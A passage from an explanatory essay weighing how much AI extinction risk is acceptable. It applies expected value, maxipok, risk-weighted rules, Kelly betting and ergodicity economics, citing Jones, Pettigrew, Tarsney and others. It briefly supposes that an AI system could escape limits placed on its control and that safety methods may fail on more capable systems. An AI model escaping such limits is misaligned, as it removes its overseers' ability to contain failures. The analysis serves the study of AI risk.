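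If γ is 1, this happens only when consumption has risen 55-fold, after 40 years and a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, it happens after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, which exceeds the 10% gain, so people shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

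His second model does not require such a figure. People decide once whether to use the AI, and he calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction they should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
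|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The 7.1% in the second row is low because a ceiling on the value of consumption leaves little to gain. When γ is 2, life today scores 6 on a scale that stops at 7. Infinite consumption would raise the score to 7, which would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would slowly close most of that gap anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Tom Houlden (2024), in a forum extension of *The AI Dilemma*, likewise found that allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

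Longer lives have a much larger effect than extra wealth because the value of extra wealth levels off, while a second century of life can be worth about as much as the first. Jones notes that lower mortality and extinction risk can be measured in the same units, since both change how many years people live.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI does not lower the death rate, but raises it from 30% to 91% when AI halves the death rate. The second result depends on comparing AI with a world in which the death rate never improves. If people could develop the same treatments a century later without risking extinction, someone who cared about the distant future would have a strong reason to wait.

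Jones assumes no risk of extinction without AI. If people could still reach an acceptable future without AI, someone following maxipok would reject every risk in the table, even those that would double how long people live. The two approaches nearly agree only in the bottom left of the table, where people are already so near the ceiling that AI can hardly raise K.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found an even sharper effect. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, they calculated that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028.)

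Jones's limit for γ = 2 is thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, mainly because the two models value life today differently. Jones uses what people pay to avoid dying, which puts today's Americans at six-sevenths of the ceiling on utility. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption falls to a bare minimum, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This puts life today above 99.99% of the ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing. It also implies that someone who consumes $47,000 a year could subsist on about a dollar a year, which is hard to believe, so Jones's figures are the better guide. In both models, how much risk is acceptable depends on how good life is now as well as on γ.

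Because of discounting, the society in Growiec and Prettner's model would even accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided it did so long enough after taking over. The minimum delay is 196 years if γ is 1.5 and 42 years if γ is 1. Someone following maxipok would reject such an AI however long the delay.

Growiec and Prettner warn that γ may be the wrong measure of caution about extinction. Economists estimate it from how individuals save and take risks with money, and nobody knows whether we can infer from such choices how much danger humanity should accept. People may also tolerate a risk of their own death because others will survive them, a reason that doesn't apply if everyone dies. Jones's model, like Bostrom's simple one, does not distinguish between these two risks, and Jones accepts that many people would disagree with this. Growiec and Prettner add that a few politicians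 and company heads will probably make the decision, and that these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to this kind of risk.

If a life is valued at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of average income in the United States. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later concluded that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified in most of the cases he modeled, even if future generations count for nothing. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) put that 1% at more than $310 billion a year for the United States and reported that some of his scenarios justify spending over 20%. People who disagree about whether to deploy AI can still agree to pay for making deployment safer, so this conclusion is easier to accept than any exact limit on risk.

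### When caution favors extinction

So far nothing has been worse than extinction. Once something is, a cautious person may no longer want humanity to survive. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a future worth +100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100. Survival has an expected value of 70 − 30 = +40. With r(p) = p², its score is

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2,

which is below the 0 for extinction. On this rule survival is worth having only if the chance of the good future is above about 71%, whereas for expected value anything over 50% is enough. Diminishing value can have the same effect. If utility rises as 1 − e^(−x/100), where x is the value of the future, survival scores about −0.07 and extinction again scores 0.

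Pettigrew used Buchak's theory to argue that longtermists, who give priority to improving the long-term future, should try to hasten extinction if they are even moderately averse to risk. In his model, humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a long happy future, with 10 billion people living extremely well for a billion years, and a one in 10 million chance of a long miserable future that is exactly as bad as the happy one is good. It also has a 1% chance of going extinct within a century, and otherwise its future is mediocre.

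A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount by working toward a painless end for humanity. The Happy Future Fund has far higher expected value. Its work adds the equivalent of about a billion years of excellent life in expectation, because survival is 100 times as likely to lead to a happy future as to a miserable one.

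Pettigrew then sets r(p) = p^1.5. This attitude isn't extremely cautious, since someone who held it would accept about 36 birds for certain in place of a 50% chance of 100. But the function gives very little weight to small chances of great improvements. The happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 but gets a weight of only about one in 32 million, while the miserable future gets a weight of about one in 7 million. The worst outcome therefore counts nearly five times as much as the best. Because preventing extinction makes both more likely in the same proportion, it lowers the overall score, and the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

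Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not cautious themselves. In one example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without asking the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where a fall would injure everyone. Five would want to go on and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone who exposes other people to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Experiments suggest that most people are averse to risk, so even a donor who isn't may have to make risk-averse choices on their behalf.

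Buchak's own principle is stricter. She says that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. Pettigrew rejects this because it would let a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is very cautious decide the choice. He points out that a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think they are too dangerous. The same example weakens his second argument, because it doesn't settle how much extra weight the cautious should get, and his conclusion depends on that weight.

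Several replies accept Buchak's theory but change the facts or values that go into it. One is that a happy future might contain goods such as art, science and love, while the lack of them would not make the miserable future any worse. Pettigrew finds that with an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund wins if these goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. With an exponent of 1.6, the Quiet End Foundation still wins even if they make it eight times as good.

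His conclusion is also sensitive to the probability of the miserable future, a figure he chose for illustration. If that probability were one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, preventing extinction would be better even with an exponent of 1.5. Nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery that precisely, which is a good reason not to act on his argument, although the probability could also be higher than he assumed.

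A more practical reply is that people can try to make bad futures less likely without ending humanity. In the simple example, raising the chance of the good future from 70% to 71% and lowering the chance of the bad one to 29% raises the score for survival from −2 to +0.8. Pettigrew considers a version of this reply in which both charities also improve the odds of better futures. If the exponent is 1.5, the Happy Future Fund then quickly overtakes the Quiet End Foundation. If it is 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until happy futures have become nearly ten times as likely relative to miserable ones. His model also leaves out later generations' ability to notice that things are going badly and change course. That ability matters a lot to a cautious person, unless the people in charge of the miserable future have made change impossible.

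One could instead reject risk-weighted scores in ethics because they sometimes rank a policy above one that everybody prefers. Pettigrew describes Ann, who is neutral about risk, and Bob, who dislikes it. Under one policy, Ann faces a coin toss for +12 or −8 and Bob gets 0. Under the other, Bob faces the toss and Ann gets 1. Both prefer the first policy, but the second produces more total welfare however the coin lands. Pettigrew seems right to reply that this objection doesn't count against his theory in particular, since anyone who judges policies by total welfare will choose the second, including someone who maximizes expected value.

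A stronger objection is that ethics may forbid ending humanity even if doing so would get the best score. Pettigrew discusses duties to past generations, who worked and sacrificed for later ones, and replies that they hoped for a worthwhile future, not survival under any conditions. This doesn't answer the objection that living people would have a right to refuse. Pettigrew is unsure what follows from his argument, and expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's account of value or with judging acts only by their consequences.

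Maxipok doesn't lead to Pettigrew's conclusion, because it treats extinction and the miserable future as equally bad failures. In the 70–30 example, it scores survival at 70% and extinction at 0%. A developer who dislikes risk could therefore disagree with maxipok without supporting the Quiet End Foundation. Suppose deploying has a 70% chance of a future worth 100, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a future worth −100. Waiting has a 58% chance of the good future and otherwise ends in extinction. Maxipok favors deploying, and so does expected value, by 60 to 58. With r(p) = p², deploying scores 30 and waiting about 34, so the cautious developer accepts a lower chance of the good future to avoid the miserable one.

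### When expected value is the reckless rule

Maximizing expected value can favor an option with terrible odds if success would be valuable enough, as in MacAskill's gamble on a larger civilization. If catastrophe is worth 0, a 10% chance of a future worth 100 has an expected value of 10, compared with 0.99 for a 99% chance of a future worth 1. A developer who maximizes expected value should therefore choose the first option, despite its 90% chance of catastrophe. If both futures are acceptable, maxipok favors the second option.

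Moderate caution isn't enough to make the developer choose the safer option. Under the square-root rule, the gamble scores 1.00 and the safer option 0.99. With r(p) = p², the scores are 1.00 and 0.98. An exponent slightly above 2 would reverse the choice. If the larger future were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the exponent would have to be above 3.

Maxipok favors the safer option here only if the smaller future counts as acceptable. If choosing that option means people can never reach anything better, the smaller future is probably what Bostrom calls a flawed realization. The safer option would then have a 0% chance of an acceptable outcome, and the gamble would have a 10% chance. Someone who wants the rule to prevent such gambles needs a less demanding standard of acceptability.

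Philosophers call a rule fanatical if, for any certain good outcome and any probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some large enough prize above the certain outcome. Expected value is fanatical if the value of the future has no upper limit. So are the square-root and risk-weighted rules, although they require larger prizes. Someone maximizing expected value would give up a certain future worth 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize worth more than a billion, while someone using r(p) = p² would need a prize worth more than a billion billion.

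Bostrom's estimates of the long-term future are large enough to make tiny probabilities a real problem for maximizing expected value. Someone maximizing expected years of life would give up a certain 10¹⁸ years (his 10¹⁶ lives of a century each) for any chance greater than one in 10³⁶ of his highest figure, 10⁵⁴ years.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every rule that avoids such choices has a serious drawback of its own. In their example, you have one year left to live. You can exchange it for a ticket that gives you a 99.9% chance of ten years and a 0.1% chance of immediate death. You can take as many tickets as you like, and each one multiplies the years on offer by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

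| Tickets taken | Years of life on offer | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 6 | 1 million | 99.4% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 2,301 | 10²³⁰¹ | 10% |
| 13,800 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁰ | About one in a million |

Every ticket looks like a good deal, since you give up a thousandth of your remaining chance for ten times as much life. But someone who takes every ticket will eventually exchange a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. There are three ways to respond. A reckless person accepts that the long shot is better than the guaranteed year. A timid person refuses some ticket, even though it would add an enormous amount of life for a tiny extra risk. A third person says each ticket improves on the one before but the last is worse than none. These preferences are intransitive, meaning they run in a circle. A dealer could exploit them by charging a small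 fee to cancel all the tickets and then offering the first one again.

Maxipok avoids the circle because it ranks options by a single number. It is extremely timid if the starting point is acceptable. If one year of life counts as acceptable, someone following maxipok would refuse even the first ticket, whatever the prize. But it can be reckless if the starting point is unacceptable. If only a million years or more were acceptable, they would give up a guaranteed 999,999 years for a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a million.

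Putting a ceiling on value is a gentler form of timidity. Suppose someone values x years of life at x/(x + 1,000), which rises toward 1 but never reaches it. They would take the first six tickets but not the seventh. At that point a million years already has 99.9% of the highest possible value, so they would refuse a further 0.1% risk even for eternal life, though a few tickets earlier they would have taken the same risk to gain a few thousand years. A lower ceiling stops the gambling sooner but gives no weight to larger benefits, while a higher ceiling allows more gambling. A ceiling on the value of the whole future also has the odd consequences described earlier, such as making today's choices depend on how well ancient or alien societies fared.

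One could also ignore very small probabilities, which Clatterbuck and colleagues list among the forms of risk aversion. If the cut-off is one in a million, a person can take about 13,800 tickets before the next one becomes worthless. That hardly seems cautious, and there is no particular reason to choose one in a million over one in a thousand. Someone could instead choose a number of tickets in advance, or let a lottery decide, without claiming that the next ticket would be a bad deal. This may be sensible in practice, but it doesn't explain why they stopped there and not one ticket later.

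Ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't help an AI developer much, because the reckless option above had a 10% chance of success, which no plausible cut-off would exclude. Maxipok with a modest standard of acceptability would reject that option. So would a strong enough aversion to risk, or a ceiling on value low enough to make the larger future worth less than 9.9 times the smaller one. A developer who relies on the ceiling has to estimate how much better the larger future would be.

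## One unrepeatable choice and the risk of ruin

Someone maximizing expected value would take a 10% chance of a future worth 100 over an almost certain future worth 1. If they could make that choice thousands of times, they would win about a tenth of the time and end up with far more than if they had always taken the safer option. A developer deploying a dangerous AI system gets only one attempt, and at those odds it will probably fail.

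People make two objections to maximizing expected value in AI strategy, and often confuse them. One is that an average is no guide to a choice that nobody can repeat. The other is that ruin prevents any later gains that could make up for it. A good answer to one may not answer the other, because the first is about a choice made only once and the second is about taking a risk too many times.

### Averages and single choices

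The traditional argument for maximizing expected value depends on repetition. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) traces this argument to the law of large numbers. As a series of independent risky choices gets longer, someone who maximizes expected value becomes almost certain to do better than someone who follows any given alternative.

Suppose you can have 1 unit of value for certain or a 60% chance of 2 units. If you gamble once, you have a 40% chance of getting nothing. If you gamble 1,000 times, you will get about 1,200 units in total, and the chance of getting less than the certain 1,000 is below one in a billion.

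The long-run argument for maximizing expected value fails for AI deployment, even though deployment is only one of the many choices a developer makes. Small wins can't balance a loss that is millions of times larger, and if the loss is extinction, there will be no later choices. A defense of expected value therefore has to work for a single choice.

The best known comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions will choose as if maximizing expected utility:

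- They can compare any two options.
- Their preferences don't run in a circle.
- If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C (independence).
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, they would accept some small enough chance of C to get A instead of B, and would refuse a large enough one (continuity).

None of these conditions requires the choice to be repeated. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) points out that expected utility can apply to one person choosing once, and that no one need ever receive the average it produces.

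But the theorem supports maximizing expected *utility*, and utility need not be proportional to value. Suppose someone thinks two Earths would be twice as valuable as one, yet refuses a gamble with a 51% chance of two and a 49% chance of none. Their choice fits the axioms if they assign a utility of 0 to no Earths, 1 to one and 1.5 to two, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.765, less than the utility of keeping one Earth. A defense of maximizing expected value must also show that utility should be proportional to value.

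Maxipok also satisfies the axioms, since it maximizes expected utility on a scale with only two values, 1 and 0. The theorem's answer to the objection about single choices therefore applies to both rules and gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The axioms are also open to dispute. Buchak's theory rejects independence. Someone rejects continuity if they would never accept even a tiny chance of extinction in exchange for any improvement in the future. That attitude is hard to sustain, because almost everything a civilization does carries some tiny risk of extinction.

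### Why it can make sense to take the long shot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends long shots more directly in *On expected utility, part 2*. He compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Anyone who takes the gamble will probably save nobody, but he gives three reasons for taking it anyway.

The first argument breaks the long shot into steps. Suppose you are indifferent between saving any number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or none. After seven such steps, you should be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 1-in-128 chance, or about 0.8%, of saving 128. The original gamble offers more lives at better odds, so you should prefer it to saving one person for certain. This works only if you accept the trade at every scale. Someone might toss a coin to save ten people rather than save five for certain, but refuse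 to risk our only Earth on a coin toss for two. Carlsmith also acknowledges that if value has no upper limit, the same reasoning leads to fanaticism.

His next argument uses an urn of 100 numbered balls. The gamble saves all 1,000 people if you draw ball 1. You can move Bob, one of the 1,000, to ball 2 without making any difference to him, because both balls are equally likely to be drawn. If you keep moving people until every ball has ten, you have a plan that saves ten people whatever you draw, which is clearly better than saving one.

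The swaps are harmless only if the value of saving each person doesn't depend on who else survives, and that condition fails when everyone might die. The swaps imply that a 1% chance of all 8 billion people dying is as bad as the certain death of 80 million. Anyone who cares about future generations should think the 1% chance is worse, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

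Finally, Carlsmith asks what the people at risk would want. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning and the certain option saves one of them at random. Each person has a 0.1% chance of living under that option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so all of them would want you to gamble.

This argument applies fairly well to a developer whose chance of success is 5% if it deploys and 2% if it waits. If everyone alive shares the same odds and cares only about surviving, everyone should want deployment, even though it will probably fail and nobody can try again. The argument applies less well when the options lead to different futures, because many of the people affected would exist in only one of them. Carlsmith himself stresses that maximizing expected utility requires consistency but doesn't determine how much any outcome is worth.

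### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney has a more surprising defense, which uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Both cautious and reckless people can accept this as a reason to prefer an option. If deploying gives a 5% chance of a good future and waiting gives a 2% chance of the same future, deploying dominates waiting.

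Usually neither option dominates. For example, a coin toss for 3 or nothing has a higher average (1.5) than a certain gain of 1, but is less likely to yield at least 1. Tarsney argues that someone who cares about the total value in the world is also very uncertain how much there is already. Their choice adds to a background amount that they don't know and can't affect.

The table adds a background with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 7. The background follows a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails than a bell curve.

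| Total value of at least | Chance with the certain gain | Chance with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| 0 | 59.1% | 61.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.5% |

The coin toss is now more likely than the certain gain to reach any given level of total value, including those not shown. Nobody who wants more total value has a reason to take the certain gain, however much they dislike risk. Tarsney proves that an option with a higher expected value dominates its rival in this way if the background uncertainty is great enough.

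The effect can be strong. With a background of this shape, a 10% chance of a future worth 100 dominates a 99% chance of a future worth 1 once the standard deviation exceeds about 13. Someone using Buchak's theory with r(p) = p³ would reject that gamble without background uncertainty, but must accept it with this much. But the effect is weak for tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10 billion dominates a certain gain of 1 only if the standard deviation is above about 1.4 billion. Tarsney counts this as an advantage, because it lets people refuse fanatical gambles while still taking ordinary ones.

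The result depends on the shape of the background as well as its spread. If the background follows a bell curve, the coin toss never dominates, however wide the spread, because the probability of very bad totals falls so quickly as they get worse that the certain gain always protects slightly better against the worst of them.

It also requires the background to be independent of the choice, and to add to what the choice brings about. If a decision could end humanity, nearly all of Earth's future depends on it, so the background consists of past lives and whatever exists elsewhere in the universe. A person who cares about total value everywhere should take that background into account. Someone who cares whether humanity has an acceptable future can ignore it, because human extinction would still be unacceptable to them even if distant aliens were doing well.

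### Ruin over time

The second objection starts with what happens to people who keep taking risks. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, the physicist Peters (2019) uses a gamble in which heads raises your wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. The average result is a gain of 5%, so someone maximizing expected wealth would keep playing.

But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth across many players is about 130 times what they started with, because a few players become enormously rich. A typical player has half a percent of their original wealth left, and only about one player in seven is ahead.

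Such a process is non-ergodic. London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* defines a process as ergodic if the average over many possible values at one moment equals the average over a long time in a single run. Peters notes that a group could get close to the 5% growth by pooling its money after each round. An individual can't pool money with luckier copies of themselves, and humanity can't share losses with other humanities.

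Double-or-nothing bets are an extreme case. Suppose each round gives you a 51% chance of doubling your wealth and a 49% chance of losing all of it. Each round then multiplies your expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds, your expected wealth is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, times your starting wealth, but your chance of having anything left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. The whole average comes from the roughly one case in 840 where you win all ten rounds and have 1,024 times your starting wealth.

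In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would repeatedly play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He wanted to assume that the two Earths were in separate universes, since people might eventually have settled the second one anyway. On that assumption, he did not refuse. When Cowen suggested that he would gamble humanity out of existence, Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

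The exchange became notorious after FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) quoted the sentencing judge, Judge Kaplan, as saying that Bankman-Fried was prepared to bet all life on Earth on a coin toss. Despite his crimes, Bankman-Fried was right that each round raises expected value if a second Earth is worth as much as the first.

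Someone maximizing expected value never has a reason to stop, because one more toss always raises the expected value. But playing forever makes extinction certain. A person following maxipok would refuse the first toss, because one Earth already counts as acceptable.

### How much to stake

Gamblers have a well-known answer to this problem, which John Kelly published in 1956. They should stake only part of their wealth, choosing the fraction that makes it grow fastest over the long run. If someone stakes a fraction f on the 51% bet, the average growth in the logarithm of their wealth is

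g(f) = 0.51·ln(1 + f) + 0.49·ln(1 − f).

This is highest when 0.51/(1 + f) = 0.49/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the gambler should stake 2% each time. The table compares average wealth after 1,000 rounds with the wealth of the median gambler, who wins 510 rounds.

| Stake each round | Average wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 2% | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 4% | 2.22 | 1.00 |
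| 10% | 7.37 | 0.05 |
| 100% | About 400 million | 0 |

Raising the stake always increases average wealth, but raising it above 2% lowers the median gambler's wealth. The same method makes Peters's gamble a good one. If you stake a quarter of your wealth on each toss, you gain 12.5% or lose 10% of it, and it typically grows by 0.6% a round.

People worried about AI have extended this rule to civilization. They argue that science and technology are excellent bets on average, and that societies should keep making them. Leaded gasoline and thalidomide turned out badly, but people recovered, and the gains from other inventions were far larger. A civilization that tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, will suffer some accidents and still prosper. But if each failure would kill everyone, its chance of surviving all ten is one in 1,024. Developing such a technology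 means staking everything, which Kelly's rule forbids however good the odds.

Kelly's rule gives a good argument against repeatedly taking existential risks, but a much weaker one against a single decision to deploy. The rule maximizes growth over many rounds, and a developer may face only one. It also assumes that the gambler can choose the size of the stake, and nobody can stake just 2% of humanity's survival on a system that would kill either everyone or no one. A developer can sometimes divide the bet, for instance by testing a weaker version or limiting what the system can control, though not if the system can escape those limits. Developers should divide the bet wherever humanity would survive a failure at that stage.

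A gambler can avoid losses by not betting, but if the default risk is 98%, a developer that waits will probably still lose everything.

Kelly's rule is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, and a developer facing a single choice could likewise maximize the expected logarithm of the future's value. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any option with any chance of extinction scores minus infinity. The rule therefore can't rank the options when all of them risk extinction, which is when the developer most needs guidance. It scores deploying with a 5% chance of success the same as waiting with a 2% chance, and it would also score a 99.9% chance the same as a 0.1% chance.

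Assigning extinction a tiny positive value avoids the tie, but the result then depends on how tiny. Suppose today's world is worth 1, and the choice is between a 90% chance of a future worth 10 and an 85% chance of a future worth 1,000, with extinction otherwise. If extinction is worth 10⁻ᵏ, the expected base-10 logarithms are 0.9 − 0.1k for the first option and 2.55 − 0.15k for the second, so the first scores higher only when k is above 33. Kelly's reasoning doesn't determine k. As k grows, the chance of avoiding extinction dominates the score, and the rule approaches maxipok with extinction as the only failure.

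### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Peters concludes from his gamble that economists went wrong centuries ago by assuming that averages over possible outcomes describe what happens to people over time, and then used psychology to explain the resulting errors. On his account, people who refuse the gamble are maximizing growth, even if they aren't cautious by nature. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, maximizing growth produces the same choices as a logarithmic utility function. He objects that expected utility averages over a "multiverse" of copies that no individual can reach.

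Doctor and colleagues reply that this misunderstands the theory. Anyone deciding under uncertainty imagines outcomes that never happen, and can weigh them without assuming they exist in parallel universes. They add that only Peters's own theory depends on ergodicity, since expected utility theory assumes nothing about processes over time.

They also give an example in which maximizing growth would be absurd. You have $10,000 and face three rounds. Under process A, each round divides your wealth by 1,000, leaving you with a tiny fraction of a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies your wealth by 10, except for a one-in-10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10⁻²⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰. More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves you with $10 million. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because each round changes the base-10 logarithm of wealth by −3 under A and by an average of about −19 under B. As in the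 extinction case, this happens because a logarithm can give an almost total loss unlimited weight.

Some experimental evidence supports Peters's theory. A group in Copenhagen gave people about $150 and had them make 312 choices between gambles with fixed sums at stake, then 312 more between gambles on a proportion of their wealth. People were more cautious in the second set, as Peters's theory predicts. Expected utility theory with a fixed utility function predicts the same attitude to risk in both. Doctor and colleagues object that people received money only at the end, based on ten randomly chosen rounds and up to a limit of about $560. The proportional gambles were also harder to work out, and people tend to be more cautious when unsure of the odds.

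Other critics think the theory is old mathematics with a new justification. Ford and Kay (2023) argue in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that no general theory of decisions can leave out psychology. In *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) objects that Peters never defines the economic problem he wants to solve, and quotes him crediting the growth rule to Kelly and claiming only a "modest contribution". Hulme and colleagues (2023), including Peters, answered Ford and Kay in a *Reply* published alongside their article, saying that the two had misread the theory. They said it makes different predictions from expected utility and does better in some experiments.

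Even if Peters is right about how people handle money, his theory is of little use to a developer making a single deployment decision, because it relies on growth rates over many rounds. A commenter on the forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* described most defenses of ergodicity economics as arguments against risk neutrality, which seems right. These defenses show that someone can reasonably refuse Bankman-Fried's game, but economists had accepted that long before, and anyone who maximizes expected utility can accept it too.

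The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb goes further than Peters. According to HdM Stuttgart's *Ergodicity and the Revolutionizing of Systems* (2021), he wrote that "the presence of ruin does not allow cost-benefit analyses". This is sensible advice for an investor who can keep their money in the bank, but a developer that could cause extinction either by deploying or by waiting has to make some comparison of the two risks.

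### A series of releases

The argument from ruin is much stronger when developers release one dangerous system after another. Suppose each release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving is 98% after one release, 55% after 30 and 13% after 100. Keeping the chance of survival above 90% over 30 releases would require a risk below about 0.35% per release.

The 30 releases might come from ten companies that make three each. Every company could then truthfully report a 94% chance that its own products cause no catastrophe, while the chance that none of the 30 releases causes one is only 55%. Somebody has to assess the combined risk, but no single company has much reason to do so.

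Judging releases one at a time can also hide their cumulative damage. Suppose civilization produces one unit of value a year, and a release each year raises that year's value by 5% but carries the 2% risk. A developer looking only at the current year compares 0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029 with 1 and decides to release. Over 30 years of such decisions, the expected total is about 23 units, compared with 30 without any releases, and there is a 45% chance that nobody is left at the end.

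A developer maximizing expected value can avoid this mistake by counting future losses, without needing a new decision theory. With 30 years at stake, the first release carries an expected loss of 0.6 units (2% of 30) for a gain of about 0.05. Ford made a similar point in a forum comment, noting that defenders of ergodicity economics often treat expected utility as if it applied only to static problems.

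Counting future losses doesn't always lead to restraint, though. If each release made the future permanently 3% better, it would multiply expected value by 0.98 × 1.03, or about 1.009. Thirty releases would raise expected value by about 32% while still leaving a 45% chance of extinction. This is a slower version of Bankman-Fried's game, and maxipok and expected value conflict for the same reason. Someone following maxipok would refuse all 30 releases if the world was safe without them.

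The 55% figure assumes that each release is an independent risk. Suppose instead that the industry's safety methods have a 10% chance of being flawed, and that each release carries a 20% risk if they are and none if they aren't. The first release still has a 2% risk, but the chance of surviving all 30 releases is now about 90%. Each safe release is evidence that the methods work. That evidence is weaker if each new system is much more capable than the last, because methods that could control earlier systems may fail on the next one.

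### Keeping options open

Extinction also removes every choice that people could have made later, including the choice to deploy a safer system. Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to be safe or fatal, so deploying now has a 50% chance of success. After a year of research it would know which. If the system turned out to be fatal, the developer could try another approach with a 30% chance of success. If waiting a year carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, its overall chance of success is

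0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 62%.

Waiting a year is better unless the background risk during that year is above about 23%. Waiting has no advantage if the developer would learn nothing or would deploy regardless of what it learned.

Both rules account for this value if one compares whole plans, including what people would do after learning more. A developer that compares only "deploy today" with "never deploy" leaves it out under either rule.

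The two rules can disagree when one choice leaves more options open after a success than another. Suppose one way of deploying has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe but locks in the system's initial values, which are equally likely to lead to a future worth 100 or 20. Another has only a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe but gives later generations a three-in-four chance of noticing and correcting a poor start. The conditional value K is 60 for the first and 90 for the second, so their expected values are 36 and 49.5.

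If both futures count as acceptable, the first option is better under maxipok because it is five percentage points more likely to avoid catastrophe. If a permanent future worth 20 counts as a flawed realization, the chance of an acceptable outcome is 30% for the first option and 48% for the second, so the second option, which leaves people able to change course, is better under maxipok.
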